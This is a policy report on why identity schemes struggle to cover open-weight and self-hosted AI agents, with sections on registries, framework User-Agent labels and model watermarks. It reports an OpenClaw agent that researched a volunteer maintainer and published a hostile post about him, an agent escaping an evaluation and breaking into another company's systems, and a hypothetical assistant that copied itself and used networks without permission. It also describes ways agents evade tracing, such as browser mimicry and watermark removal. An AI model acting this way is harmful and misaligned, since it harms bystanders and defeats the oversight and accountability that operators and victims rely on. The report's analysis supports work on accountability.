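# Limits of identity schemes for open-weight, self-hosted and noncompliant AI agents

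## What agent identity schemes do and which agents they miss

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions such as browsing, sending messages, running code or making payments. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and controls its configuration. An identity scheme gives agents identifiers that other people can check and link to a responsible party, roughly as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The purpose is attribution, or working out which operator is responsible for an agent's actions.

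Such schemes work most easily where a company runs agents for its customers and can label every one. Many operators instead run self-hosted agents on machines they control. They use a framework, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. The best-known is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that appeared in January 2026. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of OpenClaw agents at work, describes it as a local gateway that connects a model of the user's choice to messaging channels, memory, tools and a scheduler. By May, its page on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than 360,000 stars, the sixth-highest total on the site according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). New versions were still appearing in the autumn, including *v2026.10.1* (2026). What these agents do with data depends largely on how each deployer sets up the program,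 according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). No single provider governs it.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, and nobody could say who ran the agent. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had offered the project a small performance improvement. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human involved can show that they understand it, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners, so Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then went through his past contributions, looked up personal information about him, and wrote the post, which ran to about 1,100 words and accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

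It was fairly clear that the author was an agent. Willison (2026), who covered the dispute on 12 February, noted the run of crustacean emoji on its GitHub profile, a habit of OpenClaw agents. Its operator was harder to identify. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that no central actor could shut such agents down, and that finding the computer that ran one was impossible in practice. He asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they liked, but reported in a second post that nobody had and that the agent was still active. In a third post, he published its activity record, which showed 59 hours without a real break, with the attack eight hours in. He also asked anyone claiming the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

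The operator eventually made contact anonymously. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints the fourth post, which relays the operator's account. They said they had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see all of the agent's activity. They denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and did not explain why they let the agent run for six more days. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

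"Impossible" was probably too strong. Shambaugh himself later found clues to the operator's location, which he kept private, and if what the operator said is true, several model companies had a customer account behind this agent. But Shambaugh had no way to trace the agent's GitHub account to those companies' records.

### How a scheme works, and whose help it needs

An identity scheme would supply that route in four steps. An issuer gives the operator an identifier for the agent. The agent presents the identifier when it acts, and the service it is using checks it. A record then links the identifier to the operator, for anyone entitled to ask. If a scheme had covered MJ Rathbun, the agent would have submitted its identifier with its proposed code, and GitHub could have asked whoever kept the record who the operator was.

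Issuing an agent's identifier requires an issuer willing to find out who the operator is and an operator willing to disclose it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into authenticating a legal identity and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. Without authentication, the identifier can't be traced to the operator. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, required only an unverified X account to join, as Shambaugh pointed out, so a victim could learn very little from a Moltbook name.

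The software that sends an agent's requests also has to present its identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked out the case where a company runs the agent and can attach the identifier each time the agent contacts an outside service. The operator of a self-hosted agent controls that software and can delete the line that attaches the identifier. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, so nobody can enforce one identity per running agent without some tie to hardware.

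A service checking an agent's identifier must rule out that it was altered in transit, that it was forged, and that it is genuine but belongs to a different agent. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues match each of these problems to an existing tool: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and standards that bind a label to a particular piece of output. The service must still trust whoever wrote the identifier, a condition they mention but set aside. A service that has not adopted the scheme will not recognise the identifier. These checks also do not apply to an agent that presents no identifier. The paper proposes that services keep admitting such agents, perhaps with a limit on how fast they can make requests, so an operator who ignored the scheme would lose little.

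Someone must store the record, protect it and give the right people access, though it need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's identity and release it when there is cause, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Parts of this system exist today, but Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, regulations and guidelines and found none that covers an agent's identity from enrolment to accountability.

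### Three kinds of deployment

An agent's ability to avoid these steps depends on how much of its system the operator controls, particularly the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its vendor's servers.

| Deployment | Who outside can see the model's calls | Who outside can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
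| Self-hosted agent calling a vendor's model | The vendor, under a customer account | The vendor, and any service the agent uses |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | No model vendor | The company renting out the machines, and any service the agent uses |
| Locally run agent | Nobody | The internet provider, and any service the agent uses |

Self-hosted agents are least hidden when they call a vendor's model. To use such a model, OpenClaw needs a key tied to an account with the vendor. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vendor can log the text going in and out of the model, the time, the session and the account, but does not see what the agent then does in the world. The victim sees the agent's actions but none of the information the vendor can log. An investigator who has information from both can trace the agent through the vendor's logs,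 and the vendor can suspend the account.

An agent that runs on an open-weight model can still belong to this group. Many operators use such models through companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which log calls to an account just as the closed vendors do. MJ Rathbun also seems to belong here, though its operator had spread the evidence over several vendors. Even a willing vendor may not identify an agent quickly. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The two companies connected the escape to the break-in only after each had begun its own investigation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source.

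When an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented machines, no model vendor is involved in running it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues used "decentralized" deployment to cover both rented and privately owned hardware. The distinction matters for identification, because a company that rents out machines has a customer to bill and can switch the machine off. However, the company has no ready-made log of prompts and answers to search, and a victim would first have to work out which company to ask.

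If an operator can afford a machine that runs the model, the agent can run entirely on the operator's own hardware, with no outside company hosting the model. Chocron and colleagues say their tracing method does not cover agents whose models run entirely on infrastructure the operator controls. Such an agent still depends on an internet provider and on the services where it acts. The provider knows its subscriber, but network addresses change and several people may share one, so an address does not reliably identify an agent. The services can close the agent's accounts. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* managed their own email through ProtonMail and reported to their owners on Discord, and either company could have shut them out. However, an account may lead only to a pseudonym, and an agent blocked by one service can still use another.

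An operator can move from one arrangement to another without rebuilding the agent. The same study ran OpenClaw with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus and with the open-weight Kimi K2.5. An operator who doesn't want to be visible to a vendor can change the model and keep the framework, though the new model may perform worse.

### Why an agent has no identifier

An agent may carry no identifier because nobody issues one, because its operator never bothered to get one, or because its operator refuses. A service that receives an unlabelled request cannot determine which reason applies, even though the remedies differ considerably.

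Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of why some agents have no identity issuer in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report delivered in August to Australia's federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. Open environments share the least, since they run on public infrastructure with no central authority and every standard is voluntary. A commercial agent platform can issue identifiers to its own agents there, but they find that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. A commercial operator has no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control, and no participant can compel those agents to carry one. They conclude that significant portions of the agent population have no verifiable identity, but they do not estimate how large those portions are. The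 finding rests on an argument about who is in a position to issue or require identities, which seems sound as far as it goes.

Reid and colleagues say that the standards for decentralised credentials are mature but that there is no widely trusted issuer. Their model for one is Let's Encrypt, the free, automated service that helped make encrypted websites nearly universal. Chan and colleagues suggested the same model for user-run agents in 2024 and left the details to future work. Two years later, according to the Australian account, no standards body had taken on the task. Withdrawing a credential is also awkward without a central provider. The usual solution is to make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for agents that run for months.

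The comparison with Let's Encrypt is limited because a website certificate shows that someone controls a domain but does not have to name them. A machine can test that control, so certificates can be free and automatic. Shambaugh's test with the unique key was similar in that it could have shown that a correspondent controlled MJ Rathbun's accounts without identifying the correspondent. An issuer that wanted to identify a legal person would need documents, a phone number or a bank card, and Reid and colleagues warn that such checks are hard to scale. Issuers do exist where somebody has already done the checking. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let cardholders at two Australian banks authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant and the banks can each recognise that an agent made the purchase.

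Many operators have probably never bothered to get identifiers for their agents, though the evidence is indirect. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities and that 45.6% run them on shared keys. These figures cover how organisations manage agents internally, so they are weak evidence about identifiers shown to strangers and no evidence about hobbyists. They do suggest that even organisations with staff to manage identity neglect it. Hobbyists have even less reason to bother, since OpenClaw runs without any registration. Many of these operators might adopt identifiers if there were an issuer and the framework had a sensible default.

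Refusal is harder to deal with, and an operator's reason for leaving an agent unidentified can change. MJ Rathbun was unidentified at first because no issuer ran a scheme that its operator could have joined. But the operator also spread the agent's work across vendors and then came forward without giving a name. Those actions look more like a choice to stay unidentified, which a free certificate would not have changed.

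The Australian finding does not settle what can be done about refusers. Reid and colleagues expressly leave out cases where a human breaks agreed rules, and their statement that no participant can compel an agent to carry an identity describes an environment where taking part in any standard is voluntary. A refuser may still need a service from a company that can set conditions. Chan and colleagues considered a fraudster who avoids identifiers by personally running the agents that make scam calls. They suggested that the telephone company demand an identifier before connecting the agent to the network. Such a service is a chokepoint if agents need it and if few enough firms provide it that a rule on those firms would reach most agents.

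## Four views of what identity requirements can achieve

If a telephone company refuses to connect agents that have no identifier, a fraudster has to get an identifier, find another company or stop making calls. Writers on agent identity disagree about which of these would usually happen. Some think the firms that agents depend on could make nearly every operator register. Others expect requirements to burden honest operators and miss dishonest ones. A third group wants identifiers mainly for consequential actions, and a fourth would rather trace an agent after it does harm than register every agent beforehand. Several writers supply arguments for more than one view, because they propose a measure and then list ways around it.

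### Enforcement at chokepoints

The case for enforcement starts from the fact that an agent can't run without computing power and can't do much business without money or accounts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls this the resource constraint thesis and applies it to an AI system that secretly copies its own trained parameters to escape oversight. The copy does nothing until it has a machine to run on, and machines cost money. If courts will enforce contracts with registered agents but not with unregistered ones, companies that sell computing power have a reason to turn unregistered agents away.

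The algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", is a proposed new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It would link an agent's actions to a human owner, much as know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a bank to identify customers before serving them. When no human could reasonably have prevented a harm, a court could still penalise the A-corp by taking money that the agents running it need to pursue their goals.

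A national registry would record each A-corp's owner and public keys. The owner would give a managing AI system a private key, and that system could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as spending up to $100. To buy something, an agent would present a credential signed with its key, and the seller would check the signature against the registry. Arbel and colleagues expect this to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The registry could also list an agent's limits, so that a purchase above them would fail, as a card payment does above the cardholder's limit. An investigator could later trace the signatures from an action back to the A-corp and its owner.

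Some businesses would want such assurance without any law, and Arbel and colleagues would offer owners limited liability as an inducement to join. They still think voluntary adoption would fall short, for four reasons:

- A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so had no chance to check its registration.
- Agents can present false credentials.
- Some customers, such as buyers of illegal goods, want no record.
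- Many businesses would prefer not to know, since checks cost money and drive away custom, and a business that never checked can say it had no idea.

They therefore want the law to require agents taking economically significant actions to hold and present a valid registration, and to require businesses and platforms to check it when they deal with an agent. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm, unregistered agents would lose access to legitimate finance, and anyone presenting a fraudulent credential could face civil or criminal penalties. People shopping for themselves would face no new checks.

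The duty to check could reach an unwilling operator through the companies it relies on. The operator may be impossible to find, but a bank or cloud company has an address and assets and can't easily ignore a court. Operators might instead register wherever the rules are weakest. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments can impose the rules as a condition of access to, for example, US markets and computing power, and that action by a few large jurisdictions would push others to follow.

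*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had earlier suggested a looser arrangement in which the providers of tools and services act as "distributed enforcement mechanisms". There would be no central register, and each provider would set its own conditions. A bank, for example, might admit only agents whose identifiers came from companies it trusted. Cloud companies could look for very large deployments, which are noticeable because they use so much computing power, and ask the customers running them to show that their agents carry identifiers.

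Chan and colleagues also saw that an agent could get around this by ignoring the dedicated interface many services offer software and using the ordinary website as a person would. Services could respond with tests that detect software, or by requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions. Chan and colleagues also thought many operators would stay with the dedicated interface because it was easier to use. That argument has weakened. By 2025, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes, OpenAI's Operator could compare and buy products through a web browser. The 2024 paper presented these ideas for further study and did not call for immediate adoption.

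The most ambitious recent version is in *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). The paper proposes registering every agent that engages in "consequential activity" and tying each one to an identified legal person and to the documents that set its authority. Its test case is an agent that copies itself and funds itself through stolen accounts or by selling its work. Such an agent would have to present a credential whenever it sought computing power, payment or data from someone else. On a protected device, even an agent that took over the operating system could not extract the credential for use on another machine. The paper argues that registration should begin before agents are widespread, partly because its benefits rise with the share of agents registered. An agent that registers late also has no record of who authorised its earlier actions.

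### The sceptical case

An operator who plans to do harm has the most reason to avoid an identifier. Reid and colleagues point out that where joining is voluntary, an agent without an identifier can break an agreement and come back as a different agent, with no penalty. An operator as careful to stay hidden as MJ Rathbun's seems very unlikely to sign up for a register.

People can also cheat a registration scheme. Chan and colleagues concede in *IDs for AI Systems* that people could lend their identifiers, or use an identified agent to get something and pass it to someone else, as an adult might buy alcohol for a teenager. Lending is risky because the borrower may ruin the lender's reputation. Chan and colleagues saw no easy way to track or prevent people from passing on what their agents obtain.

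Ordinary users would lose privacy under an identity scheme, while operators who stay outside it would not. Flanagan (2026) raised the privacy concern in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, after a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. People use agents to manage an illness, find affordable housing or look for work without telling their current employer. An instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and arrives in time for a secret job interview reveals much more than a record of visits to several airline websites. No single company in that transaction needs all of this information, but an identifier that stays the same across services could let somebody put it together.

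Enforcement would also give more power to the companies that do the checking. A handful of firms rent out most computing power, so Chan and colleagues warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that making them monitor customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If useful services admitted only agents from certified companies, people would have to accept those companies' terms and whatever logging they chose to do. Someone who needed an agent that worked in a less common language might find that no certified company offered one.

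A different objection applies even if every operator complies. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, accepts that the web is building an identity layer for agents, but argues that it will show a service who is making a request and not whether to allow it. Flanagan similarly distinguishes identity from permission. A service that knows which software is making a request still has little basis for deciding whether to allow it, and an agent can sometimes prove that it is authorized to take an action without disclosing who authorized it.

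In the matplotlib case, the maintainers could not have predicted from the operator's name that the agent would respond to a rejected code change with a personal attack. Chan and colleagues suggest also linking identifiers to records of past incidents, which would help a service judge an established agent. A new agent would have no such record, and an operator who could replace a bad identifier would have a clean record again. The objection about intent therefore applies mainly to using identity to decide which agents to admit, and much less to using it to work out who is responsible afterwards.

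Few of these writers want to give up on identity altogether. Reid and colleagues would like a trusted issuer, and Flanagan thinks settling liability may be the strongest reason to identify an agent.

### Partial coverage

Identifiers might be worth having even if the worst operators never use them, because some agents do harm that nobody intended. *IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that makes recommendations across many websites and malfunctions, spamming discussion forums and overloading services with badly formed requests. Each service can block the agent, but it then moves on to others. If it carries an identifier, the services can all report it to the company running it, which can see that the complaints concern the same agent and shut it down. The user has nothing to hide and may not have noticed the fault. Chan and colleagues say they don't know how much damage such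 disruption would do.

They would ask for identifiers where agents can affect the world most directly, particularly in large financial transactions and contact with humans. An agent that can telephone or message people may persuade them to do things it can't do itself. They doubt that a requirement is justified for most other activities, given the burden and the uncertain effects on society.

The proposed rate limit for unidentified agents would hardly affect a human visitor but would slow software that tries to repeat an action thousands of times. Blocking these agents entirely would penalize people who run their own agents for harmless purposes. Until those people had a simple way to get an identifier, they would have to go without the service or switch to an agent that a company runs for them.

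Others have drawn up similar lists of priorities. *Visibility into AI Agents* ranks scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals near the top, and business uses above personal ones. Arbel and colleagues describe a lighter version of their mandate, under which businesses would still have to check every agent's registration in finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure, and settings such as driving where agents affect strangers. Chan and colleagues are less definite about what a bank should do. In one passage they suggest financial services could require an identifier for significant sums, and in another they would admit agents without one but limit their speed. The difference matters for fraud, because one large transfer may be enough.

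Supporters of partial coverage also hope it would spread without compulsion. Their precedent is HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. No central authority enforced it, but it gradually became normal as browsers began to warn people about sites without it and search engines and other organisations promoted it. Large companies could apply similar pressure by avoiding agents without identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, accordingly describes linking an agent to a legal identity as an ability and not necessarily a requirement. The link might confirm only that some real person is responsible.

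The same paper points out a weakness in starting small, which is that an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it. A tool for undoing an agent's mistakes, by contrast, helps the first person who installs it. An identity scheme could work while covering few activities, but it would need many participants within them. If it attracted enough, it might stop being voluntary in practice. *IDs for AI Systems* lists the risk that identified agents might come to deal mostly with one another, putting users of other agents at such a disadvantage that they would have little choice but to join.

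Supporters of identifiers claim fairly modest benefits. In their example of scam calls, Chan and colleagues note that the police could already ask internet providers to trace network addresses. Identifiers might save investigators time without giving them any new abilities.

### Answerability afterwards

Most agents will never harm a stranger, so a register of all of them would mainly hold information that nobody needs. The alternative is to trace only the agents that do damage. In Chocron and colleagues' scheme, a vendor searches its account-linked logs for such an agent, using a signal that the victim plants in the agent's input. The customers behind other agents would not have to disclose anything to the services they use.

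On one view, the aim of identity requirements is to hold someone responsible for the harm an agent causes. Flanagan imagines an agent that, while doing a legitimate job, exceeds the budget for a trip, buys something it was told not to buy, or discloses confidential information. To decide who should pay, somebody must establish which parties were involved, what authority they gave the agent and what it did. A court can do that after the event if someone kept the records.

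The law could reward people for using identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) suggests that services need not refuse unidentified agents. Authorities could instead consider whether people who run their own agents had used identifiers or similar measures when deciding the extent of their liability. The paper compares this with US health-privacy rules, under which an organisation that has followed recognised standards may face smaller fines or fewer audits. Someone who ran an agent at home could still decline to identify it, but would be in a worse legal position if it hurt anyone. This gives careful operators a reason to comply, but the incentive is much weaker for operators who expect never to be found.

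Arbel and colleagues think operators have a reason to make tracing difficult long before anything goes wrong, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability for it. Even a well-meaning operator would, other things being equal, prefer the agent's actions to be hard to trace. In an invented case set in 2030, a household assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other AI systems to speed up a home internet connection. Together they end up using nearby networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody will claim the one that approved the connection. An A-corp's record would have survived the agents. A supporter of later tracing could reply that a vendor's logs might survive them too, but only if a vendor was involved and had kept its logs long enough.

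*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) tries to combine prior registration with later disclosure. It proposes a national identity layer for China in which agents run on their users' own machines. Every user would have to link the agent to a real person before it acts. The services the agent calls could not learn who that person was, but a lawful investigation could. The paper also describes how an offender could defeat the tracing by using a straw principal, meaning a real person whom the offender has paid or coerced, or whose identity the offender has stolen. Even if the tracing worked as designed, it would lead to the wrong person, or to someone with no money to pay damages.

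### Where the views really part

Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. An agent can be registered without every shop learning who owns it. Arbel and colleagues compare their credential to a credit card, where the merchant sees that the card is valid and the bank knows whose it is. The Chinese design and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* would also let an operator's name stay hidden until there was cause to reveal it. A scheme can also cover some agents without covering all of them. The remaining dispute is mostly about four matters of fact.

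1. Do agents depend on services that can demand identity? The enforcement view needs this to be true of most harmful agents. An operator who already owns a suitable machine doesn't have to rent one, so the demand would have to come from a bank, a telephone company or a platform. An agent that moves large sums probably needs at least one of those. An agent that publishes insults needs only somewhere to post them.

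2. Does evasion stay cheap? Arbel and colleagues remark that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a false company. If services accepted only registered agents, an evader would need the stolen identity or the false company, and another copy would not help. That would be a real gain unless such identities are easy to buy or borrow, or agents can simply pass as human visitors.

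3. Does partial coverage help? If careless operators cause much of the harm, identifying the willing ones would deal with a good part of it. If a few determined operators cause most of it, the answer depends on whether checks on payments and calls stop them or merely send them to services that don't check.

4. Can later tracing replace prior identification? Where a vendor, a landlord of computing power or a bank holds records that lead to the operator, a register may add little except speed. Where the trail ends at a pseudonym and a privately owned machine, investigators would need a link that somebody had recorded before the harm took place.

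## Can open models and open-source frameworks be made to identify themselves?

Most people who run an agent at home use a framework and a model that other people built and put online. Those developers could build in an identifier, so that an agent would carry one even if its operator never thought about it. They could have the framework label its requests, train the model to give its name, mark the text it writes, or attach conditions to the download. But operators can edit anything they download, so these measures differ mainly in how hard they are to remove.

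### Labels that frameworks send

When a program requests a web page, it normally sends a line of text called a User-Agent, which names the browser or other software. A framework could put its own name there. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes additional lines for the agent's name and version, the user it represents and the purpose of the visit. Another line would link the agent to the user's existing account with the site without disclosing who the user is.

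OpenClaw's *Web fetch* documentation page explains that the program's standard tool for reading web pages, which is on by default, currently sends a User-Agent resembling Chrome's instead of identifying the agent. One setting replaces the User-Agent and another adds extra headers, so a willing operator could label an agent in about a minute. The label still might not reach the site, because if OpenClaw can't extract a page's text, it can try again through an outside service such as Firecrawl, which makes its own request without the operator's extra headers.

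Company-run agents are not much better at identifying themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found seven whose makers publish a stable User-Agent and a list of network addresses that a site can check. Six of the 30 use Chrome-like User-Agents and connect from home or local addresses. Many agents that browse the web are built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and so send an ordinary browser's User-Agent, according to *FP-Agent* (2026). *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) placed unique pieces of text on test websites to work out which scrapers were supplying chatbots with content. Duck.ai's scraper gave its own name, while Solar's appeared as Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge.

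Developers have a practical reason to make their frameworks imitate browsers. The documentation for Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript outside a browser, warns that some servers reject requests with no User-Agent or a common default one. It recommends a descriptive name with contact details. Node.js's own default is "node". A framework that imitates Chrome will probably open more pages than one that names itself, and its users will notice.

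An honest User-Agent is also easy to copy, because any program can send any text. A digital signature would prevent copying, but the signer needs a secret key. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the index to sign its requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, rents out browsers that customers' software can control, and it adds signatures and identifying lines that those customers cannot turn off. It can do so because it runs the browsers. A key included in every download of an open-source framework would not be secret, and giving each operator a separate key would require the issuer that Reid and colleagues found missing.

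Supporters of honest defaults can reply that most people never change their settings. Someone who installs OpenClaw and leaves its settings alone currently runs an agent that looks like Chrome when it fetches a page, and one new release could reverse that for everybody who updates. But if websites began to turn away requests labelled "OpenClaw", operators would have a reason to look for the setting, and someone could publish a version with the old default restored.

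An honest default would therefore probably label many harmless agents, as long as sites treated them reasonably well. The label would name the framework but not the operator. In the matplotlib case, Shambaugh would have learned little more from it than from the crustacean emoji on the agent's profile.

### Models that give their own name

A developer can train a model to name itself and its maker when someone asks, and to admit that it is an AI. This identifies the model at most, because every copy would give the same answer. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same weights share one identity at the level of the model, however differently their operators use them.

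The answer is also weak evidence because a model produces its name in the same way as any other text, so it can be wrong, particularly if its training data included another model's answers. An operator can also change what the model says without retraining it. OpenClaw reads a file called SOUL.md that describes the agent's character and aims, and the operator can write a human name and biography there. A law may require the operator to disclose that an AI is acting, but the model's training cannot make the operator comply.

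Developers often publish a model card, a document describing how they trained a model and what it is for. Otsuka and colleagues note that a card offers no cryptographic guarantee that a running model is the one it describes. An outsider dealing with an agent usually has neither the card nor the weights to compare. Disclosure to people is uncommon even among commercial products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were AI, and business platforms generally left the matter to their customers.

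### Watermarks in the text

A watermark does not depend on the agent's answering a question. It is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, too slight for a reader to notice. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give every possible next token a score. The best-known kind of watermark works as follows:

1. A function takes the last few tokens and a secret key and uses them to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green list". The list changes as the text goes on and looks random to anyone without the key.
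2. The program raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount.
3. The model picks its next token using the new scores. If only one token makes sense, it usually still wins. If several would do, the model chooses a green one more often than it otherwise would.
4. A detector with the key later rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and each green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary. Ordinary text should contain about 50 green tokens. The detector calculates *z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)), where *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. This gives the distance from the expected count in standard deviations. If the passage has 80 green tokens, *z* is about 4.9. Fewer than one ordinary passage in 100,000 would have a count that high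 by chance.

With an open-weight model, the operator runs the program that raises green tokens' scores and can switch that step off. Researchers have therefore tried to put the preference for green tokens into the weights. One method, distillation, trains a model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, with a bonus that multiplied a green token's odds against a non-green token by about ten.

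Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, instead altered the last layer of the model, which turns its internal state into scores. Their method chooses from a limited set of green lists according to the meaning of the text so far. A paraphrase keeps most of the meaning, so the method should tend to choose the same lists for it. To test a passage, the developer divides each token's probability under the watermarked model by its probability under the original, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. A high average suggests that the watermarked model wrote the passage.

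Both groups set their detectors to falsely flag 1% of unmarked passages. The table shows the share of marked passages the detectors caught at that setting.

| Watermark and model | What happened to the model or text | Marked passages caught |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp in Llama-2-7B | Nothing | 99.8% |
| OpenStamp in Llama-2-7B | Compression of the model to save memory | 100% |
| OpenStamp in Llama-2-7B | Paraphrase by another model | 91% |
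| OpenStamp in Llama-2-7B | Further training to follow instructions, then a test on news-style text | 100% |
| OpenStamp in Llama-2-7B | The same training, then a test on replies to instructions | 70% |
| Distilled watermark in Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing | About 98% |
| Distilled watermark in Llama-3.1-8B | Further training on a specialism, then a test on other material | 28–40% |
| Distilled watermark in Llama-3.1-8B | The same training, then a test on the specialism | 15–25% |

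Paraphrasing did less damage than one might expect, although it lowered OpenStamp's detection rate to 79% on a second model, Mistral-7B. Three earlier watermarks for open models had rates between 41% and 72% across the two models. Further training did more damage, especially when the test used the same kind of text as the training. The 70% figure is more relevant to agents than the 100% above it, because agents mostly carry out instructions. In the same test, a distilled watermark kept a 95% detection rate on news-style text but fell to 9% on replies to instructions.

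People routinely train open models further to adapt them to a language or a job, without meaning to remove a watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) lists such training among four common kinds of modification, alongside compression, pruning and merging. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Scharff and colleagues report that users have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, and that merging can erase a watermark by accident. To prevent this, they simulate a merge at every step of the watermark's training. This raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by as much as 51.

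Bakshi and colleagues also tested training intended to erase the mark. Every watermark they tried weakened as the training continued, though OpenStamp was the most resistant. An operator determined enough to retrain a model can probably remove today's watermarks, but the mark will remain if the operator only downloads and runs the model. These experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, much smaller than the best open models that agents now use, so the figures may not apply to those larger models.

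A surviving mark identifies the model but not the operator, because everyone who downloads the file gets the same mark. A publisher could give each person a differently marked copy, but it would have to stop offering one public file, and the mark in a leaked copy would identify the original recipient instead of the person running it. The OpenStamp detector also has no single false-alarm rate for all unmarked text, because typical scores differ between human writers and other models. Even if that rate were reliably 1%, the detector would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million unmarked messages.

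The method cannot cover models that are already public, either. The developer has to keep the original weights private, because anyone who had them could work out the mark or use the unmarked model. Bakshi and colleagues released marked versions of four popular open models, but the originals remain available, so the marked versions are useful mainly as demonstrations. Detecting a watermark also requires a reasonable amount of text. MJ Rathbun's 1,100-word attack would have been long enough, but an agent that clicks buttons or moves money may write almost nothing that a stranger sees.

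### Licences and download conditions

A licence could require anyone who uses a model or framework to keep its identifier switched on. Some licences already contain related terms. For example, Meta's acceptable-use policy for its Llama models forbids users from presenting output as human-generated. Many other open projects, including OpenClaw, use permissive licences that require little beyond preserving the copyright notice. A company with lawyers and a reputation to protect might comply with a stricter licence. The licence would also give the developer a legal claim against an anonymous operator, but the developer would have to find the operator to pursue the claim.

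A distribution site can ask users to identify themselves before they download a model. Hugging Face already lets publishers require users to log in and share their contact details. If the site checked those details properly, it would have a list of people who had downloaded the model. The list would not show which of them was running a particular agent, and any of them could pass the file to someone not on it.

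Conditions on people who upload models may be more useful. A site could refuse a modified version of a watermarked model unless the original developer tested it and could still detect the watermark. This would catch many of the accidental losses that Scharff and colleagues worry about, since people who publish merged models want others to find them. It would not affect people who kept a modified model at home or published it on another site.

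### What happened when anyone could register an agent

Operators can also identify their agents by entering them in a public register, and one open to everybody has existed since January 2026. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for such registers on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers maintained by many computers. Registering an agent creates a token in the registrant's cryptocurrency wallet. The token can point to a file giving the agent's name, description and services, but the file is optional. According to its text, the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

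The registry grew quickly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 entries on three blockchains by 13 May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 386,665 on 26 blockchains on 3 August, and the updated *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September. These totals do not form a consistent series. For example, the August count for Ethereum is lower than the May count, so the methods must differ.

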